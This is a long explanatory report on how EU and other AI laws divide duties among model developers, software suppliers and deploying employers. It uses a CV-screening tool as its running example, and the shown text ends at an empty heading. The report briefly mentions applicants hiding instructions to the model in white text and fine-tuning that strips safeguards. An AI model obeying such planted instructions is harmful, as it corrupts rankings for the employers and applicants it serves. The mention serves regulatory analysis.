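# Duties of AI developers, suppliers and deployers while AI systems are in use: transparency, accountability and safety

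## Who makes, supplies and uses an AI system, and which laws bind them

Several organisations usually share control of an AI system once it is running. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product in its work. Laws, technical standards and contracts determine what each must disclose, which problems each must watch for and fix, which events each must report to an authority, and who pays when someone is harmed. Most of these rules are recent. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of them, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. The first American state laws on the most capable models date from 2025.

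### The parties

For example, a software company builds a tool that screens job applications and sells it to employers. The tool is built on a general-purpose model, meaning a model that can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build into many products. A recruiter at one of those employers opens the tool and finds four hundred CVs ranked from strongest to weakest.

The company that trained the model is the developer. The software company is the supplier, a term that also covers firms that only distribute a system. The employer is the deployer. The recruiter is an end user, the person who works with the output. The applicants are affected third parties. They did not choose the tool, may not know it exists, and lose the most if it ranks them wrongly.

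EU law uses different words for some of these roles. Under the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. The term covers both the developer and the supplier, so readers of EU texts have to check whether it refers to the provider of a model or of a system. If the software company had paid a contractor to write all the code for the CV tool, it would still be the provider because the tool carries its name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a jobseeker who runs a CV through a chatbot at home is not a deployer.

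An organisation can hold more than one role. A large employer that builds its own screening tool on a licensed model, and uses it under its own name, is both supplier and deployer. A developer that sells its own hiring product is also a supplier, and combining these roles can change who supervises the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models) the sole supervisor of most systems whose model and product come from the same company or corporate group. In the running example the two companies are unrelated, so supervision falls to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI systems as products in each member state.

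The EU AI Act also binds companies based outside the EU. The law firm Cooley describes it as applying globally to providers, deployers, importers and distributors that place AI on the EU market or whose AI outputs are used there. For example, it covers a software company in Texas with one customer in Dublin.

### A model and a system

The European Commission explains, in its answers to common questions about the Act, that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. In the hiring example, the model only takes in text and produces text. To turn it into a hiring system, the software company adds instructions describing the job, a connection to the store of CVs, a rule that converts the model's text into a score, a cut-off score, a screen for the recruiter and a log of what happened.

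A fault can be in any of these parts. The developer is best placed to fix a model that misreads the names of foreign universities. But if the instructions penalise career breaks, the system is unfair even if the model works perfectly, and the supplier (or an employer who edited the instructions) has to correct them.

Models and systems also attract different duties. Duties on a general-purpose model apply whatever anyone later builds on it, with extra ones for a "model with systemic risk", the EU category for the most capable models. Duties on a system depend mostly on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, along with exam scoring and credit scoring. A recipe app built on the same model as the CV-sorting software would carry no high-risk duties. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI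 systems would face no requirements under it.

AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, have no category of their own. The European Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, so both sets of rules apply to it.

### Why operation differs from testing

Operation is the period in which a system or model is running. A careful supplier will have tested the CV tool before selling it, but those tests cover only the tool as it was then and the CVs the testers had. Applicants may later start writing their CVs with AI, so that recruiters can no longer infer much from polished prose. A manager planning redundancies may find that the tool ranks existing staff as readily as applicants, a use nobody tested. The developer may replace the underlying model with a newer version, so that the supplier's test results are for a slightly different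 product from the one in use. Change after release is common enough that the Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

Rare faults are a separate problem that diligence before release cannot fully remove. If the tool garbles one CV in every 10,000 because of an unusual file format, a supplier who tests 1,000 CVs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 flawless tests, the supplier can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, which still allows for up to about 500 spoiled applications in every half million. The arithmetic also assumes that the test CVs resemble the ones that arrive later, an assumption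 that becomes less reliable as conditions change.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

A developer's internal use of a model before release overlaps with development, but it belongs to operation. Developers use new models to write code or run experiments before any customer sees them, and a model used this way has access to real systems and can damage them or leak what is on them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use as well as from release. The duties are harder to say under the EU's AI Act. Its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company cannot simply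 call everything before release "development", but it is unclear how far that definition covers a laboratory running an unreleased model.

### Telling, answering and preventing

Three kinds of duty apply while an AI system is in use. Transparency means telling other people what they need to know. Accountability means answering for what happened. Safety means preventing harm, and includes reliability and security against attackers.

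Suppose a model update causes the CV tool to mark down applicants who took parental leave. Transparency covers whether the developer told the supplier about the update, whether the supplier warned employers of the tool's known weaknesses, and whether applicants knew that software had ranked them. Accountability covers whether anyone kept records of which version ranked each applicant, and who must explain the rankings to a regulator or court and compensate for any loss. Safety means catching the change early and reversing it. It also covers applicants who hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page, and inconsistent scoring, such as the same CV getting 80 on Monday and 55 on Tuesday.

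These kinds of duty overlap. An incident report discloses what happened, creates a record that can later be used to hold someone accountable, and may let other suppliers prevent a repeat. The duties can also conflict, since a full public account of a security hole helps anyone who wants to exploit it. Accountability depends heavily on transparency. The European Commission uses hiring to illustrate why existing law was not enough. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it difficult to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged.

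### The laws and their dates

| Instrument | Who is bound | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: transparency rules (Article 50) | Suppliers and deployers of chatbots, deepfake tools and similar systems | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems |
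| EU AI Act: high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | Suppliers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | Suppliers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Developers that choose to sign | Published 10 July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the large ones | January 2026 |
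| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 2027, with parts in 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it | January 2026 |
| Japan AI Guidelines for Business | Developers, suppliers and business users, on a voluntary basis | First edition April 2024 |

The American laws in the table apply to only one party in the hiring example, the model's developer. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which neither the software company nor the employer does. Discrimination law still binds them both. South Korea's Act also covers companies further down the supply chain and counts hiring among its "high-impact" uses. Japan's guidelines match the terms used here most closely, since they address developers, providers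 and business users separately, but they are voluntary.

The EU Code of Practice is also voluntary but carries somewhat more legal weight. Developers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate to show that they meet their duties under the Act. EU legislators still described the legal effect of such codes as limited, because signing one creates no presumption of conformity.

### The 2026 postponement

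High-risk duties for tools like the CV screener now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The dates for duties on general-purpose models did not change. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of their enforcement.

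The change came through Regulation 2026/1744, widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The technical standards setting out how suppliers could comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would have checked compliance. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in summer 2026, reports that only a handful of member states had by then notified the Commission of their single point of contact, a step due a year earlier. In November 2025, the Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules start only after it confirmed that standards were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months for uses like hiring. Parliament and the Council rejected that mechanism in favour of fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. They chose the latest dates allowed under the Commission's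 proposal. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The delay may become an exemption for a product already on sale. If the supplier lawfully sells the first copy of the CV tool before 2 December 2027, that copy and all later copies of the same type and model stay outside the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) This rewards launching early, though probably less for software than for hardware, because software companies rarely keep a design unchanged for long. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change that ends the exemption as a substantial modification, the Act's term for a change large enough that whoever makes it takes on the original maker's responsibilities.

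The delay does not appear to cover monitoring and incident reporting. Article 72 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, the planned collection and analysis of data on how a system performs in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which are AI events that lead to certain listed harms. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and both articles are in Chapter IX. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they apply from the general start date of 2 August 2026.

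According to one tracker of digital regulation, Digital Policy Alert, the amendment brought the date forward for some products. Its *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying from August 2026 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, Section A. This is probably because the original Article 113 delayed the classification rule for those products, and all the duties that depended on it, until August 2027, while the new wording delays only the named sections of Chapter III.

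But the better reading is that Articles 72 and 73 formally apply but cover very little for now, and that the supplier of the CV tool owes no report under Article 73 before December 2027. Both articles bind suppliers of *high-risk* systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which was postponed. The amended Article 111 supports this reading. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to it only after a significant design change, apart from the bans on certain practices and the 2030 deadline for public authorities. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules start, and the Commission's timeline does not list high-risk duties among those that authorities have enforced since August 2026. The amended text does not settle the question,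 though, and a supplier of medical AI has more reason to worry than a supplier of hiring software.

In December 2026, the developer in the hiring example already has EU duties specific to its model, while the software company and the employer have only general ones. Both must support AI literacy among their staff. Until legislators softened this duty in July, it required both to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. If the tool chats with applicants, the software company must design it so that applicants know they are dealing with a machine. A feature that reads candidates' emotions in video interviews may fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, in force since February 2025. Data protection law, which predates the AI Act, applies throughout.

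## How duties are divided among developers, suppliers and deployers

### The problem of many hands

Suppose the CV tool rejects a qualified nurse who spent four years working abroad. The developer trained a model that undervalues foreign experience, the software company never tested for this, the employer chose a high cut-off score, and the recruiter did not review anyone who scored below it. A different choice by any of the four might have got the nurse an interview, so each can blame the other three. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

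The same problem arises in companies, including those behind oil spills and bank failures. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) criticises the usual approaches of blaming only the organisation, which treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, and blaming only individuals, which can punish people who could not have prevented the harm. Thompson still thinks individuals should answer for more than they usually do. Thompson holds people responsible if their act or omission helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. "Someone else would have done it" is no excuse, because everyone involved could say it and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance excuses only those who were neither wilful nor negligent about it, so it may not excuse a software company that never asked how its model treats foreign experience.

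Harm can be much larger than the individual faults behind it, even after everyone has taken their share of the blame. Thompson proposes that an organisation assign responsibility in advance by naming particular people to oversee how it works and correct its structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if those people fail to do so. These overseers need independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people who know an organisation well often depend on it.

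The EU's Code of Practice applies a similar idea within each developer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that developers must allocate: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. Separate companies have no common management to allocate responsibilities among them, so legislators have to do it. Thompson's account does not specify which company should get which duty.

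### The cheapest avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) compares this approach with the Learned Hand test, which American courts use for negligence. Under that test, a party is at fault if it skipped a precaution whose cost, *B*, was less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *L*. The court has to estimate all three. Under the alternative that Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred, the court only has to decide which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result.

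In an example with invented figures, the developer can fix the fault that hurt the nurse by retraining the model once for €2 million. Otherwise, each of the 500 employers using the tool must pay someone €10,000 a year to check rejected CVs by hand. Those checks would cost €5 million a year in total, so retraining would be cheaper within the first year. With only 150 employers, the checks would cost €1.5 million a year, and retraining would be cheaper only if the model stayed in use for more than 16 months.

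The 500 employers are unlikely to contribute €4,000 each to pay for the retraining themselves, because they do not know one another and each would be better off letting the others pay. The applicants, who suffer the harm, would have no part in such an agreement. A legal duty on the developer gets the retraining done without any negotiation.

Suppose a manager runs staff CVs through the tool to choose whom to make redundant. Retraining the model would not help, because a staff member's CV looks like any other CV and the developer cannot tell why it was submitted. The employer can prevent this misuse most cheaply, with a written rule and restricted logins for perhaps €500. If the fault were a line in the tool's instructions that penalised career breaks, the software company could fix it most cheaply, by deleting the line in a minute. A law that put all the duties on one party would therefore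 make the wrong party responsible for many faults.

The main weakness of Calabresi's rule is that the cheapest avoider may not know about the risk. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or do not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when several companies' components work together. The paper therefore proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are harder to apply than Calabresi's rule because they can point to different parties, but they avoid treating a company as the cheapest avoider when it has no way of learning about the fault.

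### The EU's division of duties

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, and the roles correspond fairly closely to who has control. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is whether it was trained using more than 10^23 computing operations and can generate language, images or video.

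The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and Article 55 gives its developer further duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties do not require the developer to check whether a CV-screening tool built on the model ranks applicants fairly.

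The software supplier has the longest list of duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*. Its tool must meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. The supplier must run a quality management system, assess the tool before selling it, register it, and attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. For hiring tools, the supplier carries out this assessment without an outside inspector. It must also correct faults and keep any of the tool's logs that it controls.

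Importers and distributors mostly check paperwork prepared by others. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*, a reseller in Dublin that imports a CV tool under its Texan maker's name must verify that the maker did the assessment, wrote the documentation and appointed an EU representative. A distributor later in the supply chain has less to check under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24*, mainly the CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. Neither has to test the tool, but both must withhold it if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. Both articles also require suitable storage and transport, a rule carried over from laws on physical products that matters little for cloud software.

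Deployers have the duties that depend on being present where the system is used. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the employer must follow the supplier's instructions and have trained people with real authority oversee the tool. It must also monitor the tool, tell workers' representatives and affected staff before using it at work, and tell applicants that it is in use. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the tool's purpose. The manager who used the tool to rank staff for redundancy would probably have put the employer in breach, because that use was outside the supplier's instructions.

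Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, this covers public authorities and anyone using AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. A city council that used the CV tool would have to do an assessment, while a private employer normally would not. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other duties on hiring tools. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

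A company with several roles has the duties of all of them. Recital 83 of the Act, which Springlex reproduces, gives the example of a firm that is both importer and distributor. A large employer that builds its own CV tool would likewise have all the duties in Articles 16 and 26.

### How a party changes role

A deployer can become a supplier without intending to. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three cases in which a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else takes on the supplier's duties under Article 16.

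- **Rebranding.** The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification.** The company changes a high-risk system in a way that the original assessment did not foresee, and the change either affects compliance or alters the purpose that the supplier assessed.
- **New purpose.** The company takes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, and puts it to a high-risk use. It need not change any code.

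The software company in the running example is a supplier from the start. If it had licensed a finished general-purpose chatbot and turned that into a CV ranker, instead of building its own system, the change of purpose would have made it the supplier. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), analyses this case and several harder ones. The table applies CERRE's analysis to a CV tool that the software company had assessed for entry-level jobs.

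| Change | Who is the supplier afterwards |
|---|---|
| The employer uses the tool to rank staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis | Probably the employer |
| The employer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| The employer retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Unclear |
| The employer changes the scoring weights and cut-off in the settings provided | Unclear |
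| The software company replaces the underlying model | The software company, which may have to repeat its assessment |
| HR staff use a general chatbot to summarise CVs, then rank applicants themselves | Unclear |

Many entries in the table are unclear partly because the answer depends on what the supplier covered in its original assessment. A change that the supplier foresaw in that assessment is not substantial, so a supplier that assesses its tool for all kinds of vacancy and a wide range of settings protects its customers from becoming suppliers, but takes on more work itself. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice for suppliers.

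Small updates are another difficulty, because many of them together can produce a different tool even though none may count as substantial. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of such changes, but generally favours not treating routine updates as substantial. Its member companies, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to CERRE's series, and they would benefit from a narrow reading of "substantial". CERRE's position is still reasonable, because employers would put off useful fixes if each one risked making them suppliers.

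When someone else takes over the supplier's role, the original supplier is no longer responsible for that particular system but must help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a supplier that has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one does not have to provide this help. An employer that turned such a supplier's chatbot into a CV ranker would have all the duties of a supplier but no right to help under Article 25. CERRE points out that the Act also does not appear to require the employer to tell the chatbot's supplier about the change.

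### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, such as past job applications. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, whoever fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of a new model if the fine-tuning significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

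Training computation is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold of one third is 2.1 × 10^24. If the software company fine-tunes the model on 200,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 8.4 × 10^19 operations. Because this is about 1/25,000 of the threshold, the company remains the supplier of a system and does not become the developer of a model.

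Developers often keep their training figures secret, in which case a third of the Commission's thresholds can be used instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this is a third of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk. The software company would still be at about 1/400 of the lower figure. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that reaches it has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

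The amount of computation used to fine-tune a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards or change how it scores women. This matters little for the CV tool, because the software company is responsible for the finished system anyway. It matters more when someone fine-tunes a model and republishes it without a specific intended use. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats fine-tuners as a separate group, alongside model providers, integrators and deployers. The Act has no such role, and a fine-tuner below the computation threshold will usually be neither the developer of a model nor the supplier of a system.

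A company can take on a model developer's duties without training the model. If the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, and a software company builds the model into a tool and sells it there anyway, the European Commission treats the software company as the model's provider, so it would have to document the model.

### American, Korean and Japanese divisions

The new laws in California, New York and Illinois bind only frontier developers, so they barely divide duties among developers, suppliers and deployers. This suits dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with weapons, because the developer can often prevent them most easily. The laws don't address harms that come from how a system is used, such as those caused by a deployer's badly chosen cut-off score.

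Colorado passed a law closer to the EU's approach in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers of high-risk systems and required yearly impact assessments. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes what remains as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

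Deployers keep a substantial part of the burden. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* confirms that it protects job applicants. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that small businesses that deploy such tools are not exempt. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI (mentioned in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)) delays it. An employer in Denver may therefore have duties over its CV tool eleven months before one in Dublin does. Those duties are lighter, though, because reasonable care would have obliged the employer to look for faults, while notice and review mainly help applicants challenge a decision after the tool has influenced it.

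South Korea's AI Basic Act distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that offer products or services using it. The software company is in the second group and has extra duties because hiring is a high-impact use. An employer that only uses the finished tool appears to be in neither group, and the Act treats it more like a customer. Japan's voluntary guidelines cover the employer as a "business user". Under these guidelines, the employer should use the tool only in the ways the supplier intended and take responsibility for decisions based on its output.

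### When there is no single chain

All these laws are based on a fairly orderly line from developer to supplier to deployer. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh questioned that assumption in 2023, in work on what they called algorithmic supply chains. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites them as showing that responsibility for a modular AI system falls on many organisations. Cobbe and her colleagues also argued that each organisation sees only part of the chain, up to an "accountability horizon". CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) likewise finds that real chains are far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest. It is harder to say how common these complicated arrangements are, because few researchers have mapped the relationships between actual companies.

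The division of duties depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and the supplier sends text to it over the internet. The developer can correct the model for everyone at once and can cut off a customer that misuses it. With a downloadable model, the supplier runs its own copy, and the developer can neither see what happens to that copy nor withdraw it. In the earlier example, the €2 million retraining would produce a better model, but nobody would have to install it. If the suppliers serving half of the 500 employers kept the old copy, those employers would still need €2.5 million worth of manual checks a year. The duty to update a downloadable model therefore has to fall on the suppliers, because only they can install the new version.

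EU law exempts developers of some downloadable models from preparing documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model. The exemption applies if the licence is free and open, the developer makes no money from the model, and the model's parameters are public. It does not cover models with systemic risk, and exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The separate exemption for open-source *systems* excludes high-risk uses, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so our software company's CV tool would be subject to the high-risk rules even if the company gave it away.

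Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the supplier of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component for it. Open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Read literally, the article requires a developer that publishes such a model for anyone to download to have an agreement with every company that uses it to build a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, even if the developer does not know the company exists. Publishing a model may not count as supplying it to a particular company, but the article does not settle this.

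Agents make duties even harder to divide. Suppose the CV tool becomes an agent that ranks applicants, sends the best of them to another firm's background-checking service, and books interviews through a third firm's calendar. A change in the background checks could alter who gets hired even though nobody has changed the CV tool. CERRE gives a similar example from a hospital. One system scores how risky an operation is, and another uses that score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's supplier recalibrates it as planned, and it becomes more accurate. But the second supplier tested the ward system on the old scores, so its alarms may now work less well, even though neither supplier has made a substantial modification.

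An agent may also end up in a high-risk use that nobody chose, such as when a general office assistant with access to email starts sorting applications as part of a larger task. Article 25 depends on someone having changed the system's purpose, and here perhaps nobody did. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines cover interconnected agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps to decide whether the arrangement is high-risk, but not which company is responsible for it.

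### Can small suppliers meet their duties?

A software company with twelve employees may have to show that its CV-screening tool is accurate and unbiased, even though it has never seen the underlying model's training data. The model's developer has the data and far more money, but does not have to show that the model is accurate and unbiased in hiring. This looks wrong for faults that come from the model under Calabresi's rule, which places responsibility on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The open-source exemption makes the problem worse because the developer may not even have to supply documentation.

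Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the software company chose to use the model for hiring and profits from doing so. It also does not need the training data to find many of the faults. It can take 1,000 CVs, add a career break or a foreign employer to a copy of each, and compare the scores. This test is probably cheaper for a company that knows the hiring business than for a developer whose model has thousands of other uses. If the results are bad and the developer will not help, the company can change models or decline to sell the tool.

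The 2026 amendments also make compliance easier for companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. According to Orrick, these companies get simpler documentation templates, more proportionate expectations for quality management, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes) and tailored caps on penalties. Small and medium-sized firms already had access to such measures.

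Small deployers can find faults in an AI system much more easily than they can fix them. A twelve-person company can discover that a model undervalues foreign experience, but it cannot retrain the model, and a simpler form does not change that. To get the fault fixed, the company depends on its written agreement with the developer, whose terms it may have little power to negotiate. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but their use would be voluntary.

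## What each party must tell the others and the public

The software company can ask the developer for a fix only after one of them has found the fault and told the other. The developer knows how it trained the model, the software company knows what instructions it added, and the employer knows whom it rejected. The EU AI Act requires each of them to pass on some of what it knows. Far more information flows from the developer towards the employer than the other way.

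### From the developer to the software company

Article 53 requires the developer to write two sets of documentation. The developer must show the first to the AI Office and national authorities if they ask, and give the second to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The second set must provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable those companies to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of this second set, which in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

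The authorities' version, under Article 53 and Annex XI, also includes the results of the developer's evaluations, the computing power used in training, and the methods for detecting biases in the data. The software company would probably find the bias information more useful than anything in Annex XII, because it has to show that its tool treats applicants fairly. The company can argue that it needs this information to meet its own duties, and the developer can answer that the details are a trade secret, which Article 53 also protects. The Act contains no guidance on how to weigh the company's need for the information against the developer's trade secrets.

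From December 2027, the software company can also rely on the written agreement required by Article 25(4), which must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply fully with the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement, so a developer can no longer argue that a model is not a "component". Article 25's protection for trade secrets mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3, so it does not appear to limit what the agreement must contain.

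### From the software company to the employer

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use. For the CV tool, these must state its purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may harm people's rights, and how a recruiter should oversee it. They must also explain how to collect and read the logs, and what maintenance the tool needs.

A model card is a poor substitute for these instructions. Developers publish model cards to describe a model's abilities, limits and test results, but the tests rarely reflect an employer's vacancies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, found that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts even about the model itself. The table lists what an employer would want to know about the CV tool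 but is unlikely to find in a model card.

| What the employer needs to know | Who can find out | Do the Article 13 instructions cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often the tool puts a strong applicant below the cut-off | Supplier | Probably, depending on which accuracy measure the supplier chooses |
| Whether scores differ by sex, age or country of education | Supplier | "When appropriate" |
| Which CV formats and languages the tool handles badly | Supplier | Yes, if the supplier knows that they reduce accuracy |
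| What a score of 70 means | Supplier | Yes, where applicable |
| Which version of the model produced a given score | Supplier | Not listed |
| When the underlying model will change | Developer, then supplier | Only changes the supplier planned at its first assessment |

The words "when appropriate" leave the supplier some discretion over whether to report differences between groups. Omitting those differences would be hard to defend for a hiring tool, since unequal treatment of applicants is a main reason for regulating such tools.

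### When the underlying model changes

Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. Under the old model, 120 of 400 applicants reach that score. The developer then replaces the model with a version that gives slightly lower scores, and only 80 reach it. Forty people lose an interview even though neither the employer nor the software company changed anything. The developer may describe the update in its change log as an improvement in following instructions, which could be true but would not help the recruiter.

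Notice is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to test the new version. The developer would announce the change in advance and keep the old version running for a few months. During that time, the software company would run the same few hundred CVs through both versions. It would then tell employers how much the scores had changed, whether they had changed more for some groups than others, and whether to adjust the cut-off.

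Articles 13, 25 and 53 do not set a notice period. Article 53 requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date, but the developer could arguably do that by editing a web page. The software company therefore needs its written agreement to include a notice period and a right to keep using the old version while it tests the new one. A supplier that runs its own copy of a downloadable model avoids the problem.

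All 13 developers in the Transparency Index publish a log of changes to their models, but Wan and colleagues found that at least six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, do not disclose a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without that information, a software company may struggle to tell which version it is using or how long that version will remain available.

### From the employer back to the supplier and developer

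Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the tool and inform the supplier "where relevant". If the employer has reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, its duty is stricter. It must then tell the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. (Serious incidents have separate reporting rules.)

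Most faults will first appear as something less dramatic, such as a recruiter noticing that three experienced nurses who trained in Manila all scored below 40. Three cases prove little, and the recruiter may reasonably ignore them. If 100 employers each reported three such cases, the supplier would have 300 and could see a pattern. The phrase "where relevant" gives employers little guidance on whether to send such reports, so a supplier that wants them should ask for them in its instructions and make them easy to send.

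The Act does not appear to require the software company to pass these reports on to the model's developer. Developers that sell mainly to businesses can therefore know little about how people use their models. According to Wan and colleagues, two such developers, IBM and Writer, disclose that they lack information from deployers about how much and in what ways people use their models.

A supplier and its customers can each lack information about an AI system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents using OpenAI models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use its customers will find, and they have no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves.

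### Notices to users, workers and applicants

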